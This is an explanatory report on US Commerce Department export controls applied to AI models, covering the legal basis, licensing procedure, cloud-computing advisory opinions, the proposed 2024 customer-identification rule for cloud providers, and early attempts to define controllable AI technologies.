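# US export controls on AI models: the Commerce Department's rules and their enforcement

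## How the Commerce Department controls exports, and how a model can reach foreign users

Export controls are laws that require a company to get the government's permission before it sends certain goods, software or knowledge abroad. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons exports, the Treasury runs sanctions, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cover nuclear technology, and the Commerce Department handles most of what remains. Commerce mainly controls "dual-use" items, meaning civilian products that also have military, terrorist or police uses, such as machine tools and advanced chips.

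Since 2018 Commerce has tried several times to bring AI models into this system. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers. Most users of a leading model never receive the file. They send questions to the developer's computers, which send back answers. Lawmakers wrote export law with goods and documents in mind, and it covers the file fairly well, but how it applies to the answers is much less clear.

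### The statute and the rulebook

Commerce gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which became law in August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill and is now chapter 58 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021). Formally, the President controls exports and the Secretary of Commerce acts for him. In practice, a Commerce agency called the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules, issues the licences and pursues violators. The rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

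Congress attached a statement of policy to the power, directing the government to use export controls only after weighing the effect on the American economy, and only as far as national security or foreign policy requires. It also noted that controls by one country alone work less well on items that buyers can easily get elsewhere. It wanted the system to be transparent, predictable and timely.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can control "items", which ECRA defines as commodities, software and technology. Technology is information needed to develop, produce or use an item. The definition does not mention services, and much of the later argument about AI stems from that omission. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rules cover every item inside the United States, every item of US origin anywhere in the world, and some foreign-made items. BIS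 calls all of these "subject to the EAR", which means only that it has jurisdiction over them. Many such items appear on no control list, or need a licence for only a few countries, as BIS notes in its general guide to the rules.

### Three ways to require a licence

The most familiar method is to put the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) that encodes the type of item. In 4E091, which BIS created for model weights in January 2025, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An exporter looks up the entry, finds the reasons for control, and checks which destinations need a licence for those reasons. The list is public and applies to every exporter. Entries are hard to write because BIS has to describe in technical terms which items it means. BIS keeps a temporary series of numbers, called 0Y521, for items whose final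 place on the list it has not settled. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use this series for AI once it has worked out which technical features of a model cause concern.

An end-use or end-user control depends on who the buyer is or what the buyer will do with the item, so the same item may go to one buyer freely and to another only with a licence. The best-known example is the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. An interagency committee votes on additions within 30 days of receiving a proposal, according to the copy of the rules at CustomsMobile, and a department that loses the vote can appeal. Other end-use controls name no organisation. One is the November 2026 rule on rented computing power, which the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final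 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes in detail. Under this rule, a seller of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre that provides large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters in China or another country in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. The weakness of such a control is that BIS has to show what the seller was aware of. Knowledge under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, however, so a seller cannot simply ignore warning signs.

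Finally, ECRA allows Commerce to tell people they need a licence "either individually by specific notice" or by amending the rules. Lawyers call the individual notice an is-informed letter. It takes effect at once and binds only the recipient, and the public may never see it. In June 2026, Commerce sent one to the AI developer Anthropic about two of its models. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

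An is-informed letter still needs a legal basis. One provision of the EAR, for instance, allows BIS to send a letter where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military-intelligence services of China, Russia or certain other countries. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not require formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, S&P Global (2026) reported. Those departments review licence applications, but they have no assured say in whether a letter creates the need for a licence. At the same hearing, the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that major policy now arrives in private letters to individual companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Such letters are hard to reconcile with the "predictable" system in ECRA's statement of policy, although their speed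 and secrecy also make them useful in an emergency.

### What counts as an export

A licence requirement applies only when somebody exports, reexports or transfers the item. If a company in California emails a design file that is controlled technology to a customer in Germany, that is an export. If the German customer forwards the file to Brazil, that is a reexport, and American law covers it even though no American takes part. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, as when the German customer passes the file to someone else in Germany or uses it for a military purpose.

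The company can also export the file by showing it to an engineer in its California office who is a foreign person. BIS treats this as a "deemed export" to the country of the engineer's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. US citizens, green-card holders and certain protected people such as refugees do not count as foreign persons, but someone on an ordinary work visa does. A parallel rule treats such disclosures at offices abroad as "deemed reexports". AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so the rule affects them heavily. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model but would restrict the developer's own foreign staff, possibly including the people needed to fix the safety problem that worried the government.

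A deemed export requires a "release", which is defined more narrowly than in everyday usage. A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange technology or source code in speech or writing. BIS explained in a 2016 rule, discussed in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, that merely glimpsing an item is not necessarily enough. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although sending object code out of the country is still an export. Lawyers disagree about whether a model releases technology or source code when it answers a foreign user's question.

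Handing over a password or decryption key needs the same authorisation as handing over the technology, if the sender knows that the key will lead to an unauthorised release. A company that stores or sends an unclassified file abroad under strong end-to-end encryption does not export it, provided that nobody else gets the means to decrypt it and that the company does not deliberately store it in a Country Group D:5 country. A developer could therefore keep an encrypted backup of its weights in Ireland, for example, without exporting them. This exclusion would not cover running the model there, because the computers need the weights in readable form.

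### Foreign products of American technology

US jurisdiction also extends to goods that have never been in the United States. For example, a foreign product is subject to the EAR if controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of its value. The threshold is usually 25 per cent, but it is 10 per cent for the most heavily restricted destinations, and for some sensitive items any controlled US content is enough.

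The foreign direct product rule reaches further, because it can cover products that contain nothing American. It applies to items made abroad directly from specified US technology or software, and to items made in a factory whose essential equipment is a product of such technology. A chip from a Taiwanese factory can qualify because of the machines that etched or tested it. There are several such rules, and each applies only when an item matches both a product description and a destination or type of customer. The version for advanced computing chips applies worldwide, which is how Washington can attach conditions to a data centre in Malaysia that uses chips from Taiwan. BIS kept that worldwide reach in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster.

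In January 2025 BIS extended the same idea to models. It treated controlled chips abroad as the factory equipment and the weights that developers trained on them as the product. The definition also covered weights that someone later adjusted with further training or compressed by quantization, which stores each number less precisely. The provision was still in the April 2026 edition of the rules, but BIS had never enforced it, and in November 2026 BIS removed the ECCN it depended on.

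### How officials decide on an application

An exporter who needs a licence applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which charges no fee. BIS's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* gives the government 90 calendar days from registration to settle the application or refer it to the President. BIS has the first nine days to check the classification and then approve the application, announce that it intends to refuse it, return it because no licence is needed, or pass it to the other departments.

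Defense, Energy and State then have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at most of these issues as well as sanctions and human-rights matters such as crime-control equipment. A department that wants a denial must cite its legal grounds, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection.

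When the departments disagree, the case goes to the Operating Committee, whose chair normally decides alone. A dissenting department has five days to appeal to a more senior committee, which votes by majority. It can then appeal to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, and finally to the President. Congress made an exception relevant to AI in section 4822 of the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, which allows the Operating Committee to decide disputes over "emerging or foundational technology" by majority vote. The other departments can therefore outvote Commerce at the first stage.

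A review can take longer than the 90-day limit because the clock stops while the applicant answers questions, officials check on the foreign buyer, or other governments provide assurances about how the buyer will use the item. If BIS intends to refuse, the applicant has 20 days to respond, and then 45 days to appeal after a final refusal. A licence covers only the items, uses and parties in the application, and BIS can revoke it without notice.

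### When the public gets a say

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before the rule takes effect. ECRA lifts this requirement for export controls. Section 4821 exempts export-control functions from the APA's rulemaking provisions and, with narrow exceptions, from its provisions on judicial review. BIS regularly uses the rulemaking exemption. In its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), it cited the exemption as its reason for changing the rules without prior notice and comment. The President must still notify a committee in each house of Congress before amending the EAR, and explain the reason for the change.

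Section 4817, which FindLaw prints in full, makes an exception for new technologies. It orders the President to run an ongoing process across departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and not already covered by existing controls. The process must include a notice and comment period. Commerce then sets controls on the technologies identified, and must at least require a licence to export them to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo.

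The statute is less clear about what Commerce can do quickly. Section 4817 lets it use "interim controls", and the one example it gives is telling a person that an export needs a licence, which is what an is-informed letter does. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic cited this provision. The provision applies to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires a comment period, so on the plainest reading Commerce must take comments before it imposes an interim control. The government's best reply is that an interim control would be of little use if it had to wait for a full round of comments. The general exemption in section 4821 doesn't help the government here, because it lifts the duties of the Administrative Procedure Act but leaves ECRA's own comment period in place. However, the exemption also lifts ordinary judicial review, so it is uncertain who could hold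 Commerce to the comment period.

BIS often makes large changes through an interim final rule, which becomes binding before BIS collects comments on it. BIS used this form for *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which introduced the control on model weights, and for *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule on rented chips. The rule on rented chips took effect the day it was published, November 19, 2026, and its comment period runs until January 19, 2027. Companies have to obey such a rule in the meantime, but they can still persuade BIS to change it.

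### Who does what inside Commerce

BIS writes and enforces the controls, but another part of Commerce tests models. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had analysed Anthropic's models itself, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology. BIS can therefore use its legal powers to restrict a model based on the center's technical findings.

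Two other Commerce agencies have a stake in AI export controls. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the President on communications and internet policy, including AI policy. The International Trade Administration promotes American exports, including AI, so the Commerce Secretary is responsible for both promoting AI exports and restricting some of them.

The Commerce Department does not always draft its own rules. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that its rented-chips rule had been "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

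### Five routes across the border

These controls depend on someone noticing an export. A crate of chips has a shipper, a customs form and a destination. A model's abilities can reach foreign users or developers in five ways, most of which leave far less for an official to see.

| Route | What happens | What a regulator could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer or theft of weights | A copy of the model itself goes abroad | A licence application or the developer's transfer records; a theft only if somebody detects it |
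| Hosted access | Foreign users send questions to a model that stays on the provider's servers | Account, payment and network records, all in the provider's hands |
| Distillation | A developer trains its own model on another model's answers | Suspicious volumes or patterns of questions, which the provider sees first |
| Open publication | The developer posts the weights for anyone to download | The posting itself, but not everyone who copies or runs the model |
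| Rented chips | A foreign developer trains its own model on chips in someone else's data centre | Chip sales and the data centre; the tenants mainly through the operator's records |

Weights are the easiest of these to fit into export law, because a copy of the file is a definite thing that leaves one place and arrives in another. But they have had no ECCN of their own since November 2026, so a licence requirement for them would most likely have to come from an end-use control or a letter. That requirement would restrain only people who intend to obey it, so preventing theft depends mostly on the developer's own security.

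A provider of hosted access has records of use, but they may not show the user's citizenship or residency, which determines whether a deemed export has occurred. An internet address shows neither. In June 2026, Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the two models off for everybody. Distillation is even harder to detect, because each question may look like ordinary use. The sign of distillation is the massive number of questions, which a careful developer can spread over many accounts.

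An openly published model is not subject to the EAR. The rules treat software or technology as "published" once its owner has made it available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, and posting it on a public website is enough. BIS still controls some published encryption software and computer files that direct a machine to make gun parts, but the April 2026 edition of the EAR contained no such exception for AI models.

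A second limit would make such an exception harder to write. The emergency-powers law behind US sanctions bans controls on "informational materials". Section 4813 of the U.S. Code, part of ECRA, bars Commerce, with some exceptions, from using the act to regulate items that the emergency-powers law protects, and section 4817 repeats the bar for emerging technologies. This text suggests that the ban also limits the EAR, although the Harvard Law Review essay describes it as a limit that the EAR lack. Whether model weights are informational materials is a separate question, but a developer could raise it against Commerce as well as the Treasury.

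On the last route, the foreign developer obtains American computing power rather than an American model, often in a third country where the chips arrived lawfully. Officials can license the sale of the chips, but the training run that worries them may come a year later, when a different customer is using the chips. BIS has responded by making private companies monitor these customers. A January 2026 chip rule in the Federal Register allowed certain sales to China only on condition that the final recipient of the chips screen its remote users. The November 2026 rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers after delivery, even if the company that now holds the chips took no part in the original sale.

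## Cloud services: the exemption of 2009 and the customer checks proposed in 2024

A cloud provider rents out computing power. A customer opens an account, sends programs and data over the internet and pays for the hours it uses, while the machines stay in the provider's data centre. In the most basic form, infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies processors, storage and network connections, and the customer decides what software to run on them. AI developers without enough chips of their own can train models this way.

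From January 2009 until November 2026, BIS took the view, set out in letters to individual companies, that renting out computing power was generally not an export. In 2024 it proposed a rule under different legal powers that would have required American providers to identify their foreign customers. It appears never to have finalized that rule.

### Three letters

A company unsure how the EAR apply to its business can ask BIS for an advisory opinion, a letter based on the facts the company describes. In October 2008 a company asked about "grid" and "cloud" computing, where a customer's job runs on whichever machines in a large pool are free. The company told BIS that the provider had "no visibility to the actual application run by the customer".

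The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) replied on January 13, 2009, that the "service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR" because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user. The EAR cover items, and someone who rents a processor receives no item. If the provider sends the customer controlled software to make the service work, or unpublished manuals or advice on how to use it, those transfers are ordinary exports.

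The company also asked who is responsible when a customer takes data out of the cloud, such as a controlled design computed there. BIS reasoned that the customer gets the main benefit of sending the data, so the provider is not the exporter unless it acts as the customer's agent. But BIS noted that a customer outside the United States cannot be the exporter either, because the term's definition covers only people inside the country. BIS did not say who the exporter would be in that case.

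Since the service was not subject to the EAR, BIS concluded that a provider had no duty to ask about a customer's nationality. But an American who knows that a service will directly help someone build chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missiles in certain countries, still needs a licence. BIS also warned that Treasury sanctions might still apply.

In 2009, companies could ship some computers abroad without an individual licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, even remotely. BIS had therefore already restricted remote use by attaching a condition to the exported machine. In another of its answers that year, it decided that the condition did not apply to a cloud in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on.

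BIS's list of *Advisory Opinions* dates the second letter, "Cloud Computing and Deemed Exports", to January 11, 2011. The letter concerned foreign technicians employed by cloud providers in the United States, who may be able to read customers' controlled files when they maintain servers. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), BIS answered that the provider needs no deemed-export licence for these employees, because it is not the exporter of the customer's data.

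Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) found the first letter's logic hard to reconcile with the usual approach to exports, and said the second had produced "no clear victor". In practice, as the law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) pointed out, the two letters put the burden of compliance on the cloud user. An American manufacturer that stores a controlled drawing on a rented server therefore has to worry about who administers the server, although the provider is much better placed to know.

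By 2014 companies were selling access to finished programs as well as to computing power. One company asked the Bureau of Industry and Security about an online shop whose customers run an application on the seller's server and never download it. The bureau's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the reasoning of 2009: the foreign user sends in data and gets processed data back, so "there is no export of software", although there may be an export of technology. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* gave the example of Adobe Photoshop, which a foreigner can use on an American server as if it were installed at home, without receiving a copy.

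In the same letter, BIS addressed whether the company needed a licence to let certain foreign governments use a more sensitive product, restricted encryption software, on its server. BIS saw no basis for requiring one, since no software had left the country. Under this approach, the test is whether code leaves the country, regardless of what the user can do with it, so the letter bears on the dispute over AI models that answer questions from abroad.

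### What companies built on the letters

The letters bound BIS only loosely. A division director signed each of the 2009 and 2014 letters, and BIS warned in the first that different facts might lead to different obligations. The software industry still treated them as settled guidance. The lawyer DeButts (2014) wrote that the third letter completed the guidance on how companies could sell online software and storage abroad without export authorisation. On this reading, a provider did not have to monitor what customers did on its servers, but it was responsible for activity it actually knew about.

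Morgan Lewis (2014) warned clients that several common practices could bring an exempt cloud service back under the EAR without the provider noticing. An article in the National Law Review gave the example of platforms that load a small program onto the user's computer to make the service run faster. Because that program crosses the border, sending it is an export even if the rest of the service is not.

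Ordinary software companies could manage these problems, but the exemption became a matter of national security after BIS began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. Suppose a Chinese developer wants several thousand restricted chips. An American seller cannot ship them to Shanghai without a licence, which BIS would probably refuse. But the developer can rent the same chips from a data-centre company in Malaysia that bought them lawfully, send its training data there and download the finished model a few months later. The chips stay in Malaysia, and under the 2009 reasoning, renting them out does not export anything to China.

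The law firm Wiley Rein confirms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that, before November 2026, US export controls did not stop data centres from giving remote access to customers in places where the hardware itself would have needed a licence. Unlike an owner, the developer in the example can lose access if the provider ends the lease, but that may not matter much for a single training run.

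In 2025, BIS announced that it would withdraw its January 2025 rule on AI chips and model weights. National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* observed that, without the rule, no US export control would restrict the provision of cloud infrastructure. This is slightly too strong, given the exception for weapons, but that exception would not reach an ordinary commercial training run. In November 2026, BIS narrowed the exemption by requiring a licence for chips for data centres that serve large Chinese customers. This requirement resembles the condition on exported computers that BIS had set aside for clouds in 2009.

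### The proposal to check customers

The government first became interested in cloud customers because foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking American targets from them and moving on before investigators caught up. On January 19, 2021, the day before he left office, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984*, directing the Commerce Secretary to propose rules requiring providers to verify foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added duties about AI training and foreign resellers.

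Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the statute behind most US sanctions. During a declared emergency, it lets the President regulate dealings in which foreigners have an interest, whether or not anyone exports an item. BIS could therefore propose checks on cloud customers without reversing its opinions. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, which BIS proposed on January 29, 2024, would have gone into a part of Commerce's regulations separate from the EAR. The executive orders called for public comment, so BIS published it as an ordinary proposed rule rather than an interim final one.

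The central duty was to run a written "customer identification program". Banks have long had to do something similar, under the name "know your customer". The provider would have collected at least:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service;
- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times;
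- for a company, the country under whose law it exists and the names of its beneficial owners.

The proposed rule defined a beneficial owner as an individual who held at least 25 per cent of the customer or exercised substantial control over it. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were US persons, the remaining duties would not have applied. Otherwise the provider would have had to verify identities, with documents or by other means, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who the customer was. It could have designed its own procedure to suit its size and risks. BIS decided against requiring national identification numbers because earlier comments had persuaded it that checking them would be too burdensome. Providers would have had to keep the records for two years after an account was closed or last used, and certify their programmes to Commerce every year.

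The AI provisions would have applied to training by any foreign person, including developers in allied countries. A provider that knew of a transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large model capable of aiding cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. BIS left the technical threshold for such a model to later notices, and suggested it might include the amount of computing used. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip, and how the customer protected its model weights against theft. The customer would not have needed a licence to continue training.

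BIS gave examples of what would have to be reported. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer, provides part of the investment as computing credits, and has reason to believe the developer will train a covered model. In another, a training run starts below the threshold but turns out, partway through, to be producing a more capable model than planned, and the duty to report would arise at that point.

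If Commerce found that a foreign person, or many people in one country, were using American cloud services for cyberattacks, it could also have restricted or banned their accounts for up to a year at a time.

Providers could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks if they ran a programme against abuse that identified warning signs, watched for them and responded, with oversight from senior management. Commerce would have counted in a provider's favour its cooperation with law enforcement and its membership of an industry group that shares data on threats. An exempt provider would still have had to report AI training by foreign customers.

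The proposed rule covered only American cloud providers and their resellers, and BIS specifically excluded the providers' foreign subsidiaries. A Malaysian company renting out chips it owned in Malaysia would have had no duties under the rule unless it was reselling an American provider's service. The rule would therefore have helped the US government see who trained models on American clouds, but it would not have closed the gap in the example above.

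### Objections from industry and civil society

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimated that the proposed customer checks would cost between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about resellers. The low estimate counted about 25 direct providers, while the high estimate added every telecommunications reseller in the country, for a total of 1,837 firms. BIS assumed that each identity check would take about twenty minutes and cost about $39, and that each provider would open between 100 and 1,000 relevant accounts a year. Even 1,000 accounts looks low for the four companies that BIS says dominate the market. BIS could not quantify the benefits.

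The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked the government to revise or withdraw the 2021 order. It called customer checks costly, especially for small firms, and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS at scale", and preferred that the government reward good security practice. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group, objected to BIS's definition of the services covered, which was broad enough to include networks that speed up web pages and services that translate domain names into internet addresses, neither of which anyone would use to train a model. The coalition also thought the proposal gave companies too little guidance on what would make a "risk-based" programme acceptable.

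Resellers posed a more basic problem, because a large provider may never learn the names of customers who buy its computing through another company. The coalition complained that the definition of a provider ignored who had access to customer information. BIS responded by proposing that American resellers run their own checks and that providers require the same of foreign resellers, ending the relationship within 30 days if a foreign reseller failed to fix known problems. But BIS admitted that it could not estimate the number of foreign resellers, because providers treat that as confidential business information.

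Privacy groups objected to the whole approach. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* argued that the rule would make large-scale collection of personal data a condition of using basic internet services. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) supported the government's aim but raised concerns about the security of stored identity documents and the loss of customers to foreign providers that ask fewer questions. BIS had tried to limit the security risk by requiring encryption or similar protection and restricting which employees could see the records.

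In 2021, commenters on an early outline of the checks told BIS that serious hackers were skilled enough to get past identity verification. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of US IaaS Providers* (2025) describes hackers who open accounts, use them and abandon them before anyone can investigate, with layers of resellers between them and the provider. Checks at sign-up do little to stop such customers if their false identities are convincing.

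That objection is weaker for AI training. A hacker may need one cheap server for a few days, while training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips for weeks or months. A customer who wants that many chips will usually have to negotiate a contract and show that it can pay, so the provider has time and a commercial reason to find out who the customer is. The critics had good grounds to call universal checks a poor defence against hacking, but their evidence is less relevant to checks confined to very large customers.

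### Where the proposal stands

Comments closed on April 29, 2024, the latest event in the timeline kept by Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation worldwide. AGORA, a second tracker, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. No final rule or formal withdrawal appears to have followed.

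The 2024 proposal lost part of its legal basis when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) records that revocation, but extends the underlying emergency for another year and lists Trump's own 2021 order among the measures taken under it. Commerce could therefore still finalise the basic identity checks. The reports on AI training and the explicit duty to make foreign resellers check their customers came from the revoked order, so both would probably need a new one.

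### What a provider can see

Any rule about cloud customers depends on what the provider can find out about them. Payment details are among the better evidence, because a bank or card company has usually done some checking. But they identify the payer, who may be a parent company, an investor or an agent. An address or a certificate of incorporation shows where a company is registered, which may not be where its managers work or its owners are. The IP addresses that users log in from give only a rough idea of where they are.

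Providers are less likely to be wrong about how much a customer uses, because they measure it for billing. Multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the time they were used gives an upper limit on the customer's computing. A customer who rents 1,000 chips for 30 days, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, can perform at most about 2.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A provider can use this limit to pick out the few customers who deserve a closer look.

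Ownership is much harder to establish. The customer on the contract may be a subsidiary several steps removed from the company that controls it, with each step recorded in a different country's register, if at all. The 2024 proposal called for identifying individuals who owned at least a quarter of the customer or controlled it. That works for a small private firm, but a large company with many shareholders may have no individual owner with a stake that large. The November 2026 rule depends instead on where the customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a provider often cannot determine from its own records. It has to rely on the customer's statements, commercial databases and whatever the government will tell it.

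Providers can see least about the purpose of a job. Training a new model could produce the same bill as running an old one for its users, and business customers expect their provider not to read their data. This matters legally because so many of the duties depend on what the provider knows. A provider must not deliberately avoid learning the facts, but one that follows the 2009 letter, asks nothing about nationality and respects its customers' privacy may honestly know very little. Under the 2024 proposal, each provider would have had to tell Commerce what tools it used to detect large training runs. BIS did not prescribe any tools, so the quality of the reports would have depended on how closely each provider chose to monitor its customers.

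## The options weighed before the first model rule, 2018 to 2024

Commerce began looking for a way to control AI itself, as distinct from the computers behind it, three months after Congress passed ECRA. In its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (November 19, 2018), a notice issued before it had proposed any rule, BIS asked the public how to define "emerging" technologies, how to identify which ones matter to national security, how far other countries had developed them, and how controls would affect American leadership.

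The notice listed 14 broad categories, from hypersonic flight to brain-computer interfaces. BIS gave 11 examples under artificial intelligence: neural networks and deep learning, evolutionary and genetic computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech and audio processing, natural language processing, planning, audio and video manipulation (such as deepfakes), AI cloud technologies, and AI chips. Most of these are methods or whole fields of research, which makes them hard to describe in an export rule. BIS did not mention trained models or their weights.

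Before officials could call a technology "emerging," ECRA required them to consider what foreign countries were developing, how controls would affect development in the United States, and whether controls would slow the technology's spread abroad. Industry had a further reason to worry about the label, because any technology that received it would also become a "critical technology" in the government's reviews of foreign investment. A start-up could then need official clearance to take a foreign investor's money.

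### What the commenters objected to

BIS extended the deadline to January 10, 2019, and received nearly 250 comments, according to the law firm Debevoise's *What Is On The Horizon For Export Controls on “Emerging Technologies”?* (2019). The most common complaint about the AI category was that most of it was not emerging. CDT (2019), a digital-rights group, noted that companies had used expert systems for almost 40 years and that work on natural language processing went back to the 1950s. Castro, in *Comments to the Department of Commerce on Export Controls for Emerging Technologies*, urged BIS to leave AI and machine learning out altogether. R Street, in *Comments to U.S. Department of Commerce*, warned that controls could weaken an American advantage, since much of the world built its AI applications with American software libraries and cloud platforms.

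The Internet Association, a trade group for large internet companies, asked in its *Comments on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2019) for at least one detailed proposed rule, with 90 days for comment, before anything became binding. It opposed any controls that lacked a clear path to agreement among the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of countries that coordinates export controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. It also asked BIS not to restrict what companies share with their own foreign employees. Under the association's definition, a technology would stop being "emerging" once anyone abroad produced it, which would have excluded nearly all of AI.

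In *ANPRM on Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies*, Matheny (2019) compared the possible targets for BIS on behalf of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. He thought AI software was a poor target because it is easy to steal and hard to define, and he included model weights among the things officials could not practically list. He also thought a vague rule would make careful researchers share too little, while less scrupulous ones exploited the ambiguity. He made an exception for narrow controls on tools for censorship and mass surveillance.

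Matheny also advised against controlling AI chips, because China had replaced Intel's processors with its own after an earlier US restriction. He preferred controls on chipmaking machines, which are huge, fragile and expensive, and come from a few companies in democratic countries.

The commenters were right that BIS could not usefully license a field such as computer vision. Their argument is weaker for one company's trained model, which can be valuable because nobody else has a copy. BIS can also define such a model more exactly than a research method. But weights are as easy to copy as any other software, so Matheny's point about theft still holds.

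### The control on imagery software

The first AI control to appear after the notice was much narrower than the commenters had feared. In BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020), the bureau required a licence to send one kind of program anywhere except Canada. The program had to be specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of AI suited to recognising images, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. Geospatial imagery includes satellite pictures, and a point cloud is a set of measured points that together describe a surface. The program also had to meet all four of these criteria:

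- It has a graphical interface in which a user marks objects, such as vehicles or houses, to produce examples of what the network should and should not find.
- It reduces variation among the positive examples by adjusting their scale, colour and rotation.
- It trains the network to detect the object from the positive and negative examples.
- It uses the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its rotational pattern.

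An exporter could check a product against this list without knowing the buyer's plans. But a program that did the same work without a graphical interface would not have been covered. The entry reads almost like a description of a particular product. In *BIS Amends Regulations Governing Export and Reexport of Geospatial Imaging Software* (2020), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs said it believed that the control arose from a request to classify an existing program, which officials then decided was too sensitive to leave uncontrolled.

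BIS classified this program as 0D521, under the temporary 0Y521 series. The control took effect on January 6, 2020, the day BIS published it, and BIS accepted comments for the next two months. The only exception to the licence requirement was for exports by or to US government agencies.

A control in this series lasts one year unless BIS extends it, and BIS has to ask other countries to adopt it too. The United States made its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021. BIS therefore extended the control twice, the second time until January 6, 2023, as it explained in *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022).

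The control seems to have lapsed in January 2023. Two years later, BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of these temporary entries, still listed that end date, with no further extension. CustomsMobile's copy of the supplement, checked in June 2026, has the same date. The program is still in the table, but that doesn't show the control is in force, because the table also includes an epoxy whose end date passed in 2016.

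### Early arguments for controlling users

BIS asked for advice again in August 2020, this time about "foundational" technologies. *Identification and Review of Controls for Certain Foundational Technologies* (2020) invited examples of controls based on the user or the use. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2020) supported such controls and said that action on particular companies and transactions would often work better than restrictions on a whole industry.

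In a joint response summarized by Microsoft (2020), Microsoft and OpenAI argued that controls based on a technology's performance would quickly go out of date and could not separate good uses from bad ones, since the same facial-recognition system can find a missing child or a dissident. They preferred to restrict dangerous users and uses, but admitted that the knowledge this requires "can be difficult to obtain".

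One proposal was to build the restrictions into the technology itself. Software would verify who was using it and for what, tags would apply the same restrictions to anything derived from it, and secure hardware would block unauthorised code. This would be easiest for a model that stays on the developer's servers. Someone who has the weights can run them with different software, so the checks would have to withstand deliberate attempts to remove them.

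### What officials and unnamed sources said in 2024

By the spring of 2024 the government had restricted AI chips and proposed the checks on cloud customers, but had no control aimed at general-purpose models. On May 8, Reuters' *US eyes curbs on China's access to AI software behind apps* (2024) reported that Commerce was considering one. Most of the details came from unnamed sources. A later version in the Taipei Times added the likely target countries.

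| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Commerce was considering export restrictions on closed-weight models | Three unnamed people |
| The computing threshold in the October 2023 executive order could decide which models were covered | Two unnamed US officials and another unnamed source |
| The control would probably target Russia, China, North Korea and Iran | One unnamed source |
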